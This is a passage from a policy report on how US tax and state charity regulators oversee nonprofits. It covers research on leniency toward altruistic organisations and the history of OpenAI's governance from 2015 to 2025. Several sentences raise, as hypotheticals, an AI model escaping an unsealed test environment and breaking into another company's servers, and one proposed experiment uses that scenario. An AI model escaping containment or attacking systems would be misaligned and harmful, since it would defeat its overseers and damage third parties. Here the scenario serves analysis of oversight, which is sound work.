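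The price findings don't show whether nonprofit status makes AI developers more careful, since a developer that charges a fair price may still run dangerous tests. Researchers can use deaths and readmissions to judge a hospital's care, though they disagree about how to adjust the numbers. But if an AI developer leaves a test environment unsealed and the model happens not to escape, there may be no harm for an outsider to count.

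## How often tax and charity officials check nonprofits

US charity regulators have few staff and millions of organisations to watch. In fiscal year 2025 (the 12 months to September 2025), the IRS examined about six of every 10,000 returns that tax-exempt organisations filed.

### What a charity discloses, and what the IRS can do about it

Most charities file a yearly return called Form 990, which anyone can obtain. It covers revenue, spending, assets, lobbying, the pay of senior people and how the board works. A company's tax return is confidential, and a company without publicly traded securities can usually keep its accounts private too. Charities that take in less than $50,000 a year send only a short electronic notice, and churches file neither. A charity that earns money outside its purpose, for example by selling advertisements in its magazine, also files a tax return and pays tax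 on that income.

The form covers money and governance and has no questions about the safety of a charity's experiments. OpenAI's charity has to list its business as a related organisation but doesn't have to describe how the business tests its models.

If something on the form looks wrong, the IRS can send a letter asking about it, which it calls a compliance check, or open a full examination of the charity's books. An examiner may close the case without change, let the charity correct the problem, charge tax (including the penalties on insiders described earlier) or revoke the exemption. After revocation, donors can no longer deduct their gifts. The IRS can also backdate the revocation, and the interest on the charity's bonds may become taxable, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026). The charity can appeal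 within the IRS and then go to court.

Almost all revocations of tax exemption result from a failure to file. An organisation that files nothing for three years loses its exemption automatically, which happened 56,932 times in fiscal 2025. In the same year, the IRS revoked 44 exemptions after an examination, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

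### The hospital reviews

Hospitals offer the best view of the IRS's supervision, because Congress has ordered it to review every tax-exempt one. In 1956 the IRS ruled that an exempt hospital had to treat people who couldn't pay, as far as its finances allowed. It dropped that requirement in 1969, four years after Congress created Medicare and Medicaid. The new ruling compared two imaginary hospitals and listed six features that earned one of them its exemption:

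- an emergency room open to everyone
- a board drawn from the community
- medical privileges that aren't reserved for a small group of doctors
- care for all patients who can pay, including through Medicare and Medicaid
- surplus money spent on buildings, equipment and patient care
- surplus money spent on training and research

A hospital doesn't need all six features, and no single one is decisive. Poor patients sued over the change, but in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they couldn't show that the old rule would have got them treated. The list is also out of date. The inspector general's report *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (TIGTA, 2025) cites state regulators and others who said that several of the features are now common at taxpaying hospitals.

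In 2010 the Affordable Care Act gave exempt hospitals four more specific duties. They must assess local health needs every three years, publish a policy on financial help, limit what they charge patients who qualify for that help, and find out whether a patient qualifies before taking steps such as suing over a bill. A hospital that skips the needs assessment owes a $50,000 tax. But Congress didn't say how poor patients must be to qualify or how much help they should get, so a hospital could comply with a policy that helps very few people. The act also required the IRS to review each hospital's community benefit at least once every three years.

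The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied those reviews in *Opportunities Exist to Improve Oversight of Hospitals’ Tax-Exempt Status* (2020). From 2015 to 2019, the IRS did more than 4,700 of them and referred almost 1,000 hospitals for audit, about one review in five. From 2015 to 2018, it charged 40 hospitals an excise tax and sent more than 300 written advisories. The share of hospitals reporting that they met the rule on financial help rose from 16% in 2014 to 62% in 2016. Supervision probably explains some of the increase, but the figures are self-reported and the detailed regulations took full effect only in 2016.

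The GAO found much less checking of community benefit itself. The IRS had no audit code for it and couldn't say whether any of the almost 1,000 referrals concerned it. Thirty hospitals reported spending nothing on community benefit in 2016, though some may have left that part of the form blank. When the GAO gave the IRS a list of 37 hospitals whose forms showed zero or negative spending, the agency replied that it had referred 21 of them for further checks, always over their financial help policies or needs assessments. It said it had not referred the other 16 because they met the four duties from 2010, so a hospital could report no community benefit and still pass.

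The GAO asked Congress to define community benefit. By April 2023 Congress hadn't done so, and the IRS had made only minor changes to the form's instructions, according to the GAO's *IRS Oversight of Hospitals’ Tax-Exempt Status* (2023).

In 2022 the IRS cut its questionnaire for hospital reviews from 207 questions to 17, dropping those that went beyond the review Congress had ordered. The average review took 7.5 hours in fiscal 2021 and 3.8 in fiscal 2024, and referrals for examination fell by 98% between fiscal 2022 and 2024. Reviewers rely on the hospital's filings, its website and other public sources, and never contact the hospital. TIGTA also found 142 hospitals missing from the IRS's list of 2,645. Of these, 73 were missing because staff had used an account code instead of checking who had filed the hospital form. The IRS had stopped reviewing hospitals that claim to be churches, citing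 a lack of resources.

Better behaviour might explain some of the fall in referrals, and TIGTA wrote in 2026 that hospitals' compliance was improving. But 85% of the 75 compliance checks that IRS staff completed on hospitals in fiscal 2024 still ended with the hospital agreeing to fix something. Reviewers had already flagged those hospitals, so the figure doesn't represent hospitals in general. The IRS also used data on likely violations to choose 45 organisations for examination. By November 2024 it had started 36 of these examinations and finished none.

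Taxpaying hospitals don't get this kind of review, so nonprofit status does add oversight. The review works fairly well for checking that a policy exists, but poorly for checking whether the public benefits enough to justify tax exemptions that Whaley valued at more than $37 billion a year. Anyone supervising OpenAI's charity faces a similar difficulty, because the law doesn't set a minimum for how much the charity must benefit humanity either.

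### Charities and companies compared

In fiscal 2025, the IRS examined 889 of the main returns that exempt organisations file, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Exempt organisations filed about 1.5 million information returns that year, so the rate was roughly 0.06%. The table compares this with the rates for businesses, including S corporations and partnerships, whose owners usually pay the tax on the profits themselves.

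| Type of return | Share examined |
| --- | --- |
| Exempt organisations | 0.06% |
| Partnerships | 0.1% |
| S corporations | 0.1% |
| Other corporations, all sizes | 0.4% |
| Assets under $250,000 | 0.2% |
| Assets of $10 million to $50 million | 1.1% |
| Assets of $1 billion to $5 billion | 5.7% |
| Assets of $20 billion or more | 35.9% |

The business figures come from tracking 2021 returns until the IRS has dealt with them, while the charity figure is one year's examinations divided by one year's filings. The two methods should give similar results when examination numbers are steady, so the difference in method probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

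Size matters much more. Most charities are small, so the 0.06% rate mainly describes local clubs and food banks. A fair comparison for them is the smallest corporations or partnerships, which the IRS also rarely examines. The charity that controls OpenAI holds a stake worth many billions of dollars and should be compared with the largest companies. The Data Book has no examination rate for the largest charities, so it can't show whether the IRS checks such a charity less than a company of the same size.

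The IRS also has a financial reason to examine companies rather than charities. In closed examinations of corporate returns for 2021, IRS examiners recommended about $560 million in extra tax, or roughly $114,000 per examination. Examining a charity that owes no income tax will usually bring in much less, so an agency under pressure to raise revenue would neglect charities even if it distrusted them.

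Fox Rothschild's article emphasises that examinations of exempt organisations' main returns rose by 33% in fiscal 2025. That was an increase of roughly 220 examinations, after declines in seven of the previous eight years. By the firm's own percentages, the 2025 total was only about a third of the 2016 total. TIGTA, which counted all examinations by the IRS's exempt-organisations staff, found 15% fewer in 2025 than in 2021.

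The exempt-organisations staff grew from 550 to 868 during that decline, so a shortage of money doesn't fully explain it. Managers blamed the time spent on training recruits and on more urgent work, and credited the new staff with the increase in examinations in 2025. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 people, about 30% of the IRS, resigned or took an offer to leave (TIGTA, 2026). The division that oversees charities, pension plans and government bodies lost 723. Its official headcount of 2,171 for 2025 still included them, so about 1,450 remained, fewer than in 2021. The division completed 13,349 compliance checks in 2021 and 4,622 in 2025, and it planned to give the unfinished ones to its four remaining checkers.

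The IRS also does little to screen organisations that apply for tax exemption. It closed about 145,000 applications in fiscal 2025 and approved 88.6% of them. Since 2014 small charities have been able to apply on a shortened form. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) cites an official study of charities that the IRS approved this way between 2015 and 2019, which found that between 26% and 46% didn't qualify. Some had merely left a required clause out of their founding documents. Even so, regulators can infer less from exempt status when so many organisations can get it without meeting the conditions.

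### The states' charity staff

State attorneys general, who hold charities to their stated purposes, can ask broader questions than the IRS. *Charities Regulation 101*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes their authority over nonprofit corporations, charitable trusts, fundraising, registration and the conversion of health care charities.

Lott, Boris and colleagues surveyed the offices that oversee charities in 2013 and 2014 for *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016). They counted about 355 lawyers and other staff doing this work in 48 states and territories. In 31% of these places, the work took up less than one full-time employee, and only 19% had ten or more. The count is old, but Atkins and her co-authors, most of them state charity officials, wrote in 2025 that state resources had largely stayed the same while the number of charities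 grew. If there are still 355 staff, each must oversee about 4,500 of the country's 1.6 million charities.

Most of the charity offices' work has little in common with supervising a technology company. When asked about their most common areas of enforcement, 62% of offices named fundraising abuses, 36% named charitable trusts and 36% named governance. Nearly all wrote to charities about problems, 88% reached settlements, and 79% used litigation such as injunctions. Only 43% said charities had to notify them of a merger, and 33% said charities had to notify them of a sale of assets. An office that mostly pursues sham fundraisers would need outside experts to judge whether a developer had sealed a test environment.

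Like the public, donors often lack standing to sue. According to Atkins and colleagues, almost nobody but the attorney general can enforce the terms of a gift after the donor dies, and often the same is true while the donor is alive. In a 1997 Connecticut case, a foundation had given the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in health-related subjects, and sued after the university closed its nursing school. The state's highest court dismissed the suit because the foundation hadn't reserved any right to control the gift. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI raised a similar question about his early donations. Some states let others sue, such as a charity's own directors or people with a special interest in it.

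The rule protects charities from lawsuits by people who dislike how they spend their money. It may also leave a charity without an effective supervisor in a state with one part-time official. But it covers only claims that a charity has neglected its purpose or misused its assets, so a company could still sue for damages if a charity's model attacked its servers.

### Why a low rate proves little

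Like any count of cases, the IRS's low examination rate could reflect trust in charities, a lack of staff or a lack of violations.

The results of examinations may help show whether examiners are lenient toward charities. If examiners opened a case against a company at a 20% chance of a violation but waited for a 50% chance before examining a charity, the charities they examined would be in breach more often than the companies. The hospital figures suggest the opposite. Examiners found nothing to change in six of the seven hospital cases they closed in fiscal 2024 (86%), compared with 37% of the closed corporate cases for 2021. This is weak evidence against leniency, because seven cases are very few and examiners may struggle to prove a breach of a standard as vague as community benefit. They could also be lenient when they close a case instead of when they choose it.

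There is better evidence that a lack of resources limits checks on nonprofits than that sympathy for them does. The IRS has also cut back on examining large companies, where sympathy is an unlikely explanation. It examined 64% of the 2017 returns of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, but only 36% of their 2021 returns. *Regulation of the Charitable Sector*, a conference paper that uses survey data on charity regulators, found that state offices with more staff also did a wider range of enforcement. More staff may lead to more enforcement, or states that already care about charity abuse may hire more people.

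The clearest example of deference in these records is the law on churches. Churches don't have to apply for their tax exemption, and the IRS can't start an inquiry into one until a senior Treasury official has stated in writing a reasonable belief that something is wrong. No comparable rule protects a charity that controls an AI company.

### When the exemption becomes a threat

A government can also use an exemption to put pressure on the organisation that holds it. Bob Jones University, a Christian university in South Carolina, banned interracial dating by its students. In 1970 the IRS announced that private schools that discriminated by race would no longer count as charities, and in 1976 it revoked the university's exemption. The university argued that the tax code didn't mention discrimination and that its rule was based on religious belief. In *Bob Jones University v. United States*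 (1983), the Supreme Court sided with the IRS eight to one, holding that a charity's purpose must not be contrary to established public policy. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but warned against using exemptions to make organisations conform to the government's views.

That case was very political. In January 1982 the Reagan administration tried to restore the exemptions, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the IRS's original decision. The decision still looks like lawful supervision, because the IRS had announced a rule for all private schools years before it acted against this one, and judges reviewed what it did.

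Congress has put pressure on rich universities without accusing them of breaking any rule. In 2017 it imposed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of private universities with at least 500 students and $500,000 of endowment per student. A 2025 law raised the rate to 4% for those above $750,000 per student and 8% for those above $2 million, starting with tax years that begin in 2026. It also exempted universities with fewer than 3,000 students. A university with 20,000 students, a $50 billion endowment and $3 billion of investment income would pay $240 million instead of $42 million. Many supporters of the increase were openly hostile to the universities it would affect most, but Congress passed it as a general law, so a university can't avoid the tax by changing its opinions.

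President Trump threatened Harvard's tax exemption before any published finding that the university had broken a condition of it. In April 2025 Harvard refused the Trump administration's demands for changes to its hiring, admissions and teaching. The administration froze $2.2 billion in grants, and the next day Trump suggested taxing Harvard as a political body. In May he wrote that the government would take its exemption away. A 1998 law forbids a president to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer. A White House spokesman said that the IRS acted independently and had begun its inquiries before the president's post.

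Other charities came under similar pressure. In September 2025 a White House memorandum on domestic terrorism told the IRS to make sure exempt organisations weren't financing political violence, and ten Democratic attorneys general responded with a joint statement, according to Kelley Drye's *Uncertainty in the Charitable Sector*. Fox Rothschild wrote that the focus of the administration's public statements had moved from universities towards left-leaning groups and groups founded by its political opponents. The rise in examinations that year doesn't show that the IRS acted on this pressure, because newly trained staff would also explain it.

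A case can have merit even when the official who brings it is hostile. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, called the National Rifle Association, a gun owners' lobby, a terrorist organisation before suing to dissolve it in 2020. In 2022 a judge barred her from seeking dissolution but let the rest of the suit continue, according to a news report listed in Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations*. Two years later a jury found that the association's former chief executive had misspent its money, and ordered him to repay more than $4 million. The court rejected the most political part of the case, but an official with no grudge could also have brought the claims about money that it upheld.

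Without its tax exemption, OpenAI's charity could owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax, at the 21% corporate rate, on a $10 billion gain from selling shares. An official could threaten to revoke the exemption to demand safer testing, or to demand that the company drop a safety rule the government disliked. Anthropic and Meta have no such exemption, but a government can still pressure them through contracts or investigations.

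## Experiments, surveys and enforcement data on leniency toward altruistic organisations

The IRS's figures can't separate the effect of trust in charities from the effect of a shortage of examiners, partly because nobody knows how many charities break the rules. Experimenters avoid that problem by using hypothetical misconduct and changing only the offender's label. The effect of reputation is harder to isolate in studies of real prosecutors and inspectors, because a company with a good reputation may get a smaller fine simply for having done less wrong.

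### What people assume about a nonprofit

Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010), in *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*, showed 127 people at Stanford University a messenger bag made by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Half saw a web address ending in .org at the top of the questionnaire, and half saw one ending in .com. All rated Mozilla on 40 traits, from 1 to 7. The .org version scored 4.22 for warmth and 5.29 for competence, while the .com version scored 3.64 and 5.64. The gaps were similar when the researchers told another 123 people outright that Mozilla was a nonprofit or a for-profit.

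The competence gap affected what people wanted to buy. The researchers showed an exercise tracker to a national sample of 154 people, half of whom had first seen an advertisement for magazines about money. Among those who hadn't seen the advertisement, willingness to buy averaged 4.78 when the tracker's site ended in .com and 3.17 when it ended in .org. The gap disappeared among those who had, apparently because the reminder of money made the .org seller seem more competent. A prestigious endorsement could reverse the preference. When the Detroit Free Press praised a seller of eco-friendly laptop bags, 125 Stanford participants preferred the .com version, but they preferred the .org version when the praise came from the more prestigious Wall Street Journal.

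Someone who holds both stereotypes, that charities are kind and slightly inept, has less reason to suspect a charity of lying, roughly as the theory of contract failure predicts, but more reason to check whether it sealed its test environment properly. Participants in these experiments did not judge any wrongdoing, so the experiments measure people's initial assumptions, not how lenient they would be.

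### How people react to a scandal

A good reputation might protect an organisation in a scandal because people give it the benefit of the doubt, or it might make things worse because people expected better. *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments, with 1,372 Americans in total, that tested both ideas. Participants read about GlobalDress, an invented online clothes shop described as either an ordinary company or a nonprofit, and rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 7. They then read about a scandal and rated it again.

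| Scandal | Type of organisation | Trust before | Trust after | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive guilty of fraud | Nonprofit | 5.62 | 2.14 | 3.48 |
| | Company | 4.78 | 2.13 | 2.65 |
| Executives paid for sex in poor countries | Charity for women | 5.63 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| | Environmental charity | 5.69 | 3.61 | 2.08 |
| | Company | 4.88 | 3.30 | 1.58 |
| Supplier abused workers and employed children | Nonprofit | 6.01 | 2.64 | 3.37 |
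| | Company | 5.06 | 2.36 | 2.70 |

Trust in the nonprofit fell further than trust in the company every time, and participants were more surprised by the nonprofit's behaviour. Hornsey and colleagues concluded that people punish nonprofits more harshly. This holds for the fall in trust but not for its final level, because the nonprofit never ended up less trusted than the company. Some of the extra fall may occur because a serious scandal leaves people with much the same low opinion of any organisation, so trust falls further in the one that started higher, even if nobody is angrier with it.

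The effect on behaviour was weaker. In the fraud experiment, people's willingness to shop at GlobalDress also fell more when it was a nonprofit, but in the other two experiments it fell by about the same amount for the nonprofit and the company. *Expectancy violations after moral transgressions*, a separate pair of studies, reports that nonprofits did not attract significantly more vindictive online comments than companies.

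After the sex scandal, the charity for women kept less trust than the environmental charity, though the gap was only 0.31 points. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people may have lost confidence that the charity for women could do its job. An AI developer that promises safety might likewise lose more trust over an escaped model than over, say, unpaid overtime.

These experiments leave out the decision whether to investigate, where leniency seems most likely. Participants learned that the chief executive was guilty, whereas a regulator usually starts with a complaint that may be false. A trusted charity might benefit mostly from officials not looking into the complaint at all. Participants also didn't choose a fine, so the results are about consumers' feelings rather than enforcement.

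### Whether promises weaken demand for regulation

People can also become less keen on regulating an industry that appears to be restraining itself. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, described companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured support for stricter laws. Fairly modest programmes reduced demand for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined.

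Because it included officials, this evidence is more relevant to oversight than experiments on shoppers. It doesn't show that the officials were fooled, though, since a law has less to achieve once an industry has already cut its pollution. Whether the public loses out depends on how much the voluntary programme delivers compared with the law it replaces. Suppose a law would cut pollution by 50 units and has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected cut is 30. If companies volunteer a cut of 20 and the law's chance of passing falls to 20%, the expected cut is 26 (the 20 they volunteered, plus a 20% chance of another 30), which leaves the public worse off even though the companies made a real sacrifice.

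The companies in these experiments gained goodwill by making promises, which any company can do without becoming a charity or a PBC. If the effect carries over to AI, a joint safety pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would probably weaken demand for AI laws more than OpenAI's charity or Anthropic's trust would, because one developer's restraint does not restrain the others.

### Fines for companies with good reputations

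The best evidence on prosecutors concerns ordinary companies with good reputations, not charities. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bans American companies from bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors settle nearly all cases under the Act by negotiation, and their guidelines tie the penalty to the revenue the bribes brought in. Researchers can use that revenue as a rough measure of how serious each offence was.

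Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019), in *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied 131 bribery settlements from 1989 to 2016 with listed companies based in the United States. They used a commercial score that adds up about 60 indicators of responsible behaviour, such as charitable giving and treatment of employees, and compared each company with others in its industry in the same year. One point on their scale is roughly the gap between an average company and one that scores higher than five in six of its peers. After adjusting for the revenue from the bribes, each extra point went with a sanction about 30% lower, or $6.6 million off the average sanction of $22 million.

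Responsible companies might have paid less because their bribes were less serious in ways that the case files don't record. To account for this, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in a company's home state, adjusted for population, as a factor that would raise the company's score without affecting its bribes abroad. They reasoned that more state law pushes companies to behave responsibly at home but doesn't govern what a subsidiary does in China. Companies from states with longer codes had higher scores and received lower sanctions. By this method, each point reduced the sanction by 65%, or $14.3 million.

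The 65% figure is too high because it comes from treating a coefficient of −0.65 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The exact conversion gives a cut of about 48%, or $10.5 million. An alternative version of the calculation gives about 36%, so the estimated cut is large either way.

The method works only if the length of a state's legal code has no other connection to how prosecutors treat a company. Hong and colleagues found that companies from states with longer codes had not paid smaller bribes or gained less from them, and were no more likely to report themselves. But these states are richer, and companies based there may hire better lawyers. Controlling for local earnings and judges' salaries didn't remove the effect, though it made the estimate less precise.

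The size of the result is less certain than its direction for other reasons too. Hong and colleagues had figures on bribe revenue for only 83 of the 131 cases and estimated the rest from the size of the bribe. Companies in the same state also share a legal code, so the 131 cases provide fewer than 131 independent comparisons. An earlier version of the paper, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), estimated the difference at only about $2 million.

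A company's good works can lower its fine even if the prosecutor is unmoved by them. In Hong and colleagues' model, the two sides settle halfway between what each expects from a trial. If the government expects to gain $12 million after legal costs, and the company expects to lose $16 million including its own costs, they settle for $14 million. If jurors are likely to admire the company, both expectations might fall by $4 million, which would lower the settlement to $10 million. Hong and colleagues cite research by Cohen and Gurun, who found that companies facing jury trials direct advertising and good works to the places where the jurors are likely to live.

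The study also covers only companies against which prosecutors had already opened a case. These companies had lower responsibility scores than listed companies in general. This may be because well-regarded companies bribe less or because prosecutors are slower to suspect them, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Inspections of companies that volunteered

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a voluntary programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. The agency described the programme as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get no relief from normal enforcement if they joined and no special scrutiny if they didn't.

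Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They concluded that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of firms that joined a voluntary pollution-reduction programme, and that firms joined partly because they expected this reward.

Inspectors may have visited these firms less because the firms polluted less. To account for this, Innes and Sam estimated participation, pollution, inspections and enforcement actions separately, using data from before the programme began and records of each plant's earlier pollution and violations. This lets them look for a drop in scrutiny beyond what lower pollution would explain. It can't rule out every difference, since firms chose whether to join, and those with better managers may have been both more willing to volunteer and easier for inspectors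 to deal with.

The leniency in this case may have been good policy, because Innes and Sam found that the programme reduced pollution. Participants cut their releases of the target chemicals by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while firms that stayed out cut theirs by 43%. Some of that gap may reflect firms that would have improved anyway, and a 2007 study that allowed for general trends found no effect from the programme. In the earlier example of inspectors and nonprofits, lighter inspection attracted firms that meant to break the rules. The 33/50 programme created a similar incentive, but the EPA could check the results because firms had to report their toxic releases every year. Regulators have no comparable annual figure for how safely an AI developer ran its tests.

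The EPA later made the bargain explicit in its National Environmental Performance Track, which offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of some applications. Offering such rewards openly has an advantage over quiet leniency because outsiders can see what a company received and ask whether it deserved it.

### Charitable giving as political influence

A company can also use charity to win over the people who write the rules. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied grants from foundations linked to large American corporations and estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times the annual giving of corporate political action committees, which fund election campaigns, and 35% of corporate spending on federal lobbying.

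To separate political motives from generosity, Bertrand and colleagues looked for changes in giving that followed politicians' careers rather than local needs. For example, a company's foundation gave more to charities in a congressional district after the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. The district's poverty hadn't changed, so a purely generous foundation would have had no reason to give more. An earlier version of the study also reported that nonprofits with a member of Congress on their board were four times as likely to receive grants as similar organisations. The committee evidence is more persuasive, because well-connected charities may also be better at raising money.

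The study shows that companies give as if they expected something in return, but it does not show that politicians treated them more leniently. It also suggests a way to check a charity that controls an AI company. A journalist could compare the grants listed in the charity's yearly return with the membership of committees that oversee AI.

### Fitting leniency and anger together

The evidence only partly supports the idea that a good reputation lowers scrutiny before a scandal and increases anger after it. Innes and Sam's findings on inspectors and Malhotra and colleagues' findings on officials fit the first half, and Hornsey and colleagues' findings on shoppers fit the second. But in the bribery cases, a good reputation still seemed to help companies that had already been caught.

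One possible reason is that people expect different things of companies and charities. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that good works by an ordinary company surprise people and so earn it extra credit, while people take a charity's good works for granted and are surprised when it misbehaves. If so, Hong and colleagues' result might not apply to charities. The kind of offence may also matter. A company's record on charitable giving or staff diversity has little to do with bribery abroad, just as the environmental charity's mission had little to do with the sex scandal. In both cases, the organisation's reputation survived better than one might expect. If so, a safety-focused AI developer might get more leniency over a pricing dispute than over a dangerous test.

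The people judging the organisations also had different roles, since shoppers can express disappointment freely but a prosecutor has to consider the expense and risk of a trial. Public anger may still influence prosecutors, especially elected ones like most state attorneys general, but none of these studies measures this effect.

Harsher reactions after a scandal don't necessarily make up for lighter checking before it. Suppose officials catch 20 of every 100 violations by ordinary companies and fine each offender 10, so a violation costs a company 2 on average. If they trust charities and catch only 10 of every 100 violations, but public anger pushes the fine up to 15, a violation costs a charity 1.5 on average. Charities that were caught could fairly complain of harsh treatment, but charities as a whole would still have less reason to obey the rules.

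### What polls say about AI developers

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers ranked highest, with 50% of respondents having a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in them, followed by the US military with 49%. Respondents had slightly less confidence in technology companies and in a nonprofit research organisation such as OpenAI. Facebook, now Meta, ranked last.

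The survey provides little evidence that nonprofit status alone earns much trust. The military is not a charity, and universities differ from Facebook in many ways besides their legal form. Facebook had also just had a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data. Most respondents probably knew little about OpenAI, which released ChatGPT more than four years later.

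Polls published in 2025 suggest that the public had little trust in AI developers. The Pew Research Center reported in April that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In a Gallup poll that year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Because these questions covered companies as a group, they can't show whether people would exempt a developer controlled by a charity. They do suggest that most people want rules for the industry despite some developers' missions.

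People may not notice that a developer is a hybrid. Mozilla, which Aaker and colleagues used in their first experiment, is a hybrid because a charity owns the company that makes Firefox. The .org address made Mozilla seem warmer, but participants who saw it still agreed more strongly that Mozilla was a for-profit (4.95 out of 7) than that it was a nonprofit (2.94). Users who pay OpenAI a monthly subscription may find it just as hard to think of it as a charity's business, even though OpenAI has often pointed to its nonprofit control.

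No published experiment appears to have varied an AI developer's legal form while keeping everything else the same, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Participants could read that a developer's model had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers. The developer would be described as an ordinary company, a PBC or a company controlled by a charity. Some participants would read only an unproven allegation, since that is when the benefit of the doubt matters, and all would say whether they would open an investigation and how large a fine they would impose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.28 points that remained after the factory scandal in Hornsey and colleagues' last experiment, researchers would need about 330 people for each description. Recruiting that many investigators from attorneys general's offices would be impossible, but a smaller group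 could at least show whether officials react in the same direction as the public.

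## The record of OpenAI's supervision, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began as a charity, became a charity controlling a company with capped profits, and is now a charity controlling a public benefit corporation. Officials showed little public interest in the first arrangement and a great deal in the third. OpenAI also grew from a small laboratory into one of the best-known companies in the world over the same years, so its legal form can't fully explain the increased attention. It helps to ask whether officials could have pursued each investigation, lawsuit or concession against a company that no charity controlled.

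### The charity and the capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a federal tax exemption, and expected donations to pay for its research. As a charity, it had to publish yearly returns. Fortune (2026) used them to trace its mission statement back to 2016, when its goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". No official appears to have challenged the charity in these early years, when few people outside the field had heard of it.

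By 2018 the cost of computing was growing beyond what donors could give. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to the California attorney general. In 2019 the board therefore created a company that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. The charity controlled the company and would receive any returns above a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their money.

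The charity also transferred some of its assets to the new company in return for a stake, and checking such deals is part of a charity regulator's job. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the board had commissioned an independent valuation to ensure a fair price, and that the charity had reported the change to California. The report they cited was an annual registration renewal from November 2020, some 20 months after OpenAI announced the company. OpenAI's nonprofit status did add a duty to report, since Google could create a subsidiary without telling a charity regulator. But a form filed that late gave the state little chance to question the price before investors' money arrived.

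### The Senate hearing and the board crisis of 2023

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a licensing agency, and then whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he earned enough to pay for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

Altman's answer gave senators a reason to trust him, but he had other financial interests. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the company published in 2026, puts his personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. If OpenAI signs a large contract with one of them, he can gain without owning any OpenAI shares. These holdings don't make his answer to Kennedy false, and they may have been worth much less in 2023, but a senator weighing his incentives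 would have wanted to know about them. It is unclear from the hearing whether the answer led senators to treat him more gently, because nobody put the same questions that day to a chief executive with a large stake in their own company.

In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as directors. Microsoft had invested billions in the company but had no board seat and no vote on the decision. An investor of that size could usually insist on some say, so the charity's legal control was real. But the dismissal lasted only five days. Nearly all the employees backed Altman, and many threatened to leave. He returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

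Critics who petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 argued that the employees had been protecting the value of their stakes. OpenAI's lawyers called that claim outrageous and unsupported, and said the employees had acted out of dedication to the mission. The employees could easily have had both motives. Either way, people who stood to profit from the company had overruled the charity's board, and an attorney general can't prevent that by reminding directors of their duties.

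OpenAI argues that the charity came out of the crisis stronger. It added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft took a nonvoting observer seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024.

The crisis also drew attention to OpenAI's legal form, which exposed it to a complaint that a for-profit company such as Google could not face. In January 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status, according to Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* (2024).

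### The plan to separate the charity from the business

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run its business, while the charity would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares that plan with the structures before and after it.

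| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity's power over the business | Managed it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | For safety and security only |
| Attorneys general can supervise the business through the charity | Yes | No | Yes, within the charity's remaining powers and the new agreements |
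| Charity's shares | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus more if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years |

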